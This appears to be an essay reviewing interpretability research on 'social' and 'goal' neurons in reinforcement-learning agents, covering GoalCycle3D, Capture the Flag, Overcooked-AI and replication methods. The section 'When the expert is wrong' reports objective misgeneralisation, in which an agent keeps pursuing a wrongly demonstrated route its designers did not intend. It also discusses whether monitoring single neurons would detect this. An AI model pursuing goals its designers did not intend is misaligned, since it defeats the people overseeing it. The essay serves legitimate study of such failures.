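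Slowly changing signals can produce false matches, just as they can produce false correlations with a label. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* handles this by shifting all of one model's activation series by the same number of steps and recomputing the matching at every shift. This preserves the relations among that model's neurons and breaks only their alignment in time with the other model's neurons.

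Matching can also fail when the second agent spreads the same information over many neurons. Suppose 64 neurons each shift by 0.15 when the expert leaves, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.15. If the expert is present half the time, each neuron's correlation with a perfect presence signal is only 0.45, while the average of all 64, with their signs aligned, has a correlation of 0.97. A researcher should therefore also use regression to predict the first agent's neuron from all 512 neurons of the second. If the regression does well and the best single match is poor, the second agent has the same information but no single neuron that matches the first agent's.

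### How many runs

The simplest check needs no matching at all. The researcher repeats the whole search in each run, with the same labels, and reports the best neuron's score every time. If the neuron turns up in all of n runs, the lowest true rate p that is still compatible with the result at the 95 per cent level is given by

pⁿ = 0.05

For one run, p is 5 per cent. For five runs it is 55 per cent, and for ten it is 74 per cent.

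Bhoopchand and colleagues had enough agents to repeat the search across training runs. To compare scores, they trained ten agents of each kind, with different seeds for both the weights and the tasks. The ten seeds used to measure the social neuron's accuracy may or may not be these agents, and the team shows the goal neuron in only one agent. They chose the agent for analysis by its performance: its average CT in training had to be at least 0.80, and the ranges of its difficulty settings had to cover on average at least 55 per cent of what the team allowed. This rule doesn't favour agents whose neurons are easy to interpret, but the findings may not apply to agents that learned less well.

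### A neuron that formed during training

DeepMind had watched a neuron of this kind form in an earlier project. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base in a five-minute game of 4,500 timesteps. The agents saw the game's pixels, and each had two LSTMs for memory, one updating at every step and the other more slowly. Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games.

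The team wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" They asked each at five points in time, from the past to the near future, which gave 200 labels. For each label, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the answer from the agent's memory, using 4.5 million game situations, equivalent to 1,000 full games. They balanced the "yes" and "no" cases, held out whole games for testing, and scored each regression by AUC. They ran the same probes at several stages of training and on an untrained network.

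At the end of training, the probe detected whether both flags were lying away from their bases with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for a baseline agent trained only against copies of itself. Information about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by information about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation.

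To find single neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games, or 450,000 steps, and fitted a decision tree with only one split. The tree picks the neuron and threshold that best separate "yes" steps from "no" steps, as measured by Gini impurity. A group with a share p of "yes" steps has an impurity of 2p(1 − p). Suppose the teammate holds the flag in 100 of 1,000 steps, so the impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If a threshold on one neuron puts 95 steps above it, 90 of them "yes", and 905 below it, 10 of them "yes", the weighted average impurity of the two groups falls to 0.03, and the split classifies 985 steps correctly. They called a neuron "distinctly selective" if such a split was more than 97 per cent accurate.

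After about 45,000 games, the information that a teammate held the flag was spread across the memory. At around 200,000 games, a single highly selective neuron represented it. The fully trained agent had four distinctly selective neurons, and a self-play agent with hand-designed rewards had two. In *Capture the Flag*, which accompanied the journal publication, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) describe another selective neuron, which activates when the opponents have taken the agent's own flag. In their chart of playing strength, the agents overtake average human players at roughly 100,000 games and strong ones at roughly 180,000. The agents could therefore play well before a single neuron clearly represented the teammate holding the flag, so a search for single neurons early in training would have missed information that a probe on the whole memory could read.

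The 97 per cent threshold is weak for rare events. If a teammate held the flag only 2 per cent of the time, always predicting "no" would be 98 per cent accurate. The researchers also plot the neurons' activations separately for different situations, which is better evidence because the plots show how far apart the activations are.

It is less clear what drives the teammate neuron. No part of the training required the agents to predict what a teammate was doing, so the neuron is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce social signals without an attention loss. But the agents have separate learned rewards for a teammate picking up the flag and a teammate capturing it, and the network receives the previous step's reward as an input. A neuron that switched on at the first reward and off at the second would track whether the teammate had the flag without any view of the teammate. If the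 neuron did only this, it would stay on when a tagged teammate dropped the flag. The recordings should contain such moments, which could be used to test this explanation.

The game also displays the status of the flags on the screen. For a neuron that encodes whether an opponent holds the flag, the team measured how strongly each pixel affected the activation. In one example, the neuron was sensitive first to the opponent with the flag, then to both opponents, and to the on-screen information once the carrier had lost the flag. The neuron seems to combine several cues, and a probe on the raw pixels would show how much the display reveals about whether an opponent holds the flag.

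The 30 agents in the population aren't independent replications either, because an agent that lost too often to another copied the winner's weights. The copy kept the same neuron numbering, so several agents with the same teammate neuron could have inherited it from one ancestor.

### Stages of the DeepMind agent's training

A similar record for GoalCycle3D would be informative because Bhoopchand and colleagues describe one training run that passed through four phases: learning to move, following the expert, remembering the route, and working out the order without help. They saved copies of their agents at regular intervals. Training doesn't reorder the neurons within a run, so a researcher could score the same neuron in each saved copy. If its role had moved to another neuron, the matching methods would find that neuron. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) proposes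 pairing neurons in this way between stages of one network as well as between networks.

The fourth phase is the most interesting for the social neuron because the agent now solves the task faster than the bot, while the attention loss is presumably still training the memory to hold the bot's position. The neuron might therefore remain as easy to read as before even though clamping it no longer changed the agent's route, which would show that the agent had stopped using it.

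### When agents represent a partner at all

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents to cook soup with a partner in Overcooked-AI, and varied the training conditions to see when information about the partner appears in memory. Each partner had one cooldown for preparing ingredients and another for serving soup, which set its skill at each job as the number of timesteps between its actions. Both cooldowns came from the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The agent's own cooldown was always 2. Faster agents tended to ignore their partners, and slower ones struggled to learn.

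Each agent had a GRU memory of 128 neurons, and the main version could set the partner's job at every step. The team compared it with two other GRU agents:

| Agent | Partners in training | Sets the partner's job | Partner's skill readable from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | Varied | Yes | Best |
| Single partner | One | Yes | Second |
| No influence | Varied | No | Worst |

The main version delivered more soup with unfamiliar partners than the single-partner agent or an agent without memory. It also gave partners more time on the job they did faster. For the last column, the team ran the agents with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 seeds for each combination. They averaged the memory from the start of an episode up to a given step and trained a linear probe to predict the partner's speed at one of the jobs from that average.

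The ranking in the table is surprising because the agent without influence met a range of partners, yet retained less about them than an agent that had met only one. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent comes to represent its partner's skill when it can act on that information. This fits the DeepMind case, where the expert's presence determines whether the agent should follow the expert or rely on memory.

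The gap may have another cause. An agent that sets the partner's job tends to give fast partners the job they are fast at, so its memory may contain a record of its own choices, and a probe could infer the partner's speed from that record. The agent without influence makes no such choices. Replaying the same sequence of jobs to both agents would remove this difference.

The 20 seeds varied the starting state of the episode, not the training. The team trained each agent with five seeds per layout and kept the one with the highest score. The results therefore describe successful agents, and the five layouts are the closest thing to independent repetitions. The appendix reports 24 test partners, while the main text reports 46. Five cooldown values for each of two jobs allow only 25 combinations, which fits the smaller number. The probe's training and test episodes had different starting states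 but the same partners, so the probe did not have to generalise to a new partner.

One further experiment switched the agent's partner halfway through a 600-step episode, from one that was fast at one job to one that was fast at the other. Soup production recovered in all three layouts tested, and the memory states moved towards those seen with partners of the new type. Another experiment tested blind agents, which could sense only their own square. With new partners they averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The blind agents therefore adapt, but this behavioural result doesn't show what their memories hold.

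### Decoding where others will go

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents represent the goals of others. They trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding, which requires the agents to settle on who goes where. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and no memory. After training, the team recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and trained a linear classifier for each step to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering.

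The classifier was right 50 to 70 per cent of the time when given the first hidden layer, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It did worse when given the second layer or the raw observations, and no better than chance when given the agent's actions. Matiisen and colleagues infer that the first layer makes information about the other agents' goals more explicit.

The word "intentions" overstates what the first layer can encode. An agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. It doesn't observe the others' velocities, and without memory it can't work them out by comparing steps. The first layer can therefore only estimate where the others will go from current positions, and the classifier already beat chance at the first step. A small nonlinear probe on the observations would show whether geometry alone, such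 as which agent is nearest to which landmark, gives the same accuracy.

The study is more useful for judging how far a representation of others depends on particular partners. With the standard training method, one agent went to landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the successful episodes, so a classifier could predict its goal almost perfectly by always answering "landmark 3". The team then paired each agent with two scripted ones that always went to fixed landmarks. The agent that favoured landmark 3 completed the task 78 per cent of the time when that landmark was free, but only 5 per cent when landmark 1 was free and 2 per cent when landmark 2 was free. These three percentages come from one of five training runs, and the team saw a similar pattern in the others. When the team randomly changed the order of the agents in each training episode, the agents succeeded about as often with scripted partners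 as with trained ones. The team took its decoding results from agents trained this way.

### A human expert and a longer memory

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the DeepMind agent's recall by replaying a human expert's routes. The expert took a few seconds to get oriented and didn't run exactly the same path on each lap. The expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 8,100. The agent kept scoring well for several blocks of 900 steps after the expert left, although its training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps.

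The social neuron would probably respond to the replayed human as it does to the bot, because the LIDAR marks both as avatars. It is harder to predict whether the neuron would stay at its "absent" level for 8,100 steps. The team doesn't report the neuron's activation in these episodes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell, since the agent could forget the route while the neuron still correctly encoded the expert's absence.

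Bhoopchand and colleagues also point out that they can't tell whether the agent remembers a path through the arena or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping their order the same. That would test neuron 123 too. If the agent ran to where the blue sphere used to be and the neuron's activation rose there, the neuron would be tracking arrival at a remembered place. If the activation rose only inside the moved spheres, "inside a sphere" would remain the better description.

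### When the expert is wrong

When the bot demonstrated a wrong route for the first half of an episode and then dropped out, the agent kept running that route. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this objective misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers didn't want. They attribute it to the agent having met only near-perfect experts in training.

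The network receives every penalty as an input, so the agent could in principle have learned to abandon a bad route. In the four-phase run, an agent with the same memory did learn to test guesses against the reward. The final agent's training discouraged this by making the tasks harder whenever CT rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, which kept the agent in a range where copying the expert was rewarded.

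How much a wrong route costs depends on which one the bot demonstrates. With five spheres there are 12 different loops, if a loop and its reverse count as one:

| Number of loops | Correct moves per lap | Points per lap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right one) | 5 | +5 |
| 5 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 |

Five of the 11 wrong loops still earn a point per lap. These would be the most useful for studying the goal neuron, because each lap contains three rewarded and two penalised visits, and the agent follows the route with equal persistence throughout.

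Monitoring only the social neuron would reveal very little in such an episode, because the neuron should be at its "present" level during the demonstration and at its "absent" level afterwards, just as when the bot is right.

Neuron 123 might be slightly more informative. In the team's examples, penalties made its spikes smaller when the agent was alone but not when a noisy bot was present. If that pattern held, penalties would not shrink its spikes while the bot demonstrated the wrong route, but would after the bot left, even as the agent kept incurring them. This prediction rests on a few example episodes. For the wrong demonstration, the team shows only the agent's path, without either neuron's activation, and it did not log the data behind that plot or the published plot of the goal neuron.

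As a remedy, the team proposes training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different aims, so that the agent learns whom to copy. Such an agent would need some signal of how reliable the expert is. Repeating the search on this agent, with the expert's reliability as a label, would show whether the social neuron now encodes reliability or other neurons do.

### Replications up to December 2026

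A brief search of research papers from 2024 to December 2026 found no attempt to reproduce either the social neuron or the goal neuron, but it was too narrow to rule one out. Later work has cited the DeepMind article for other reasons. For example, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) is about cultural accumulation in reinforcement learning, a direction Bhoopchand and colleagues had proposed.

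The closest thing to a replication in a trained agent comes from Sokoban, where teams led by Bush and by Taufeeque examined agents of the same design and both found future moves encoded in the agents' memory. The Capture the Flag agents and the pairs of interacting agents in the *Nature* study, whose non-social controls had almost no shared activity, show that other tasks and networks can produce social signals, but not that a GoalCycle3D agent would develop a social neuron again. Without the original goal neuron data, a direct test has to begin with recordings from the original agent or with a newly trained one. The simpler MEDAL agent, which trains in a 20-metre arena and also had social neurons, would be the easier place to start.
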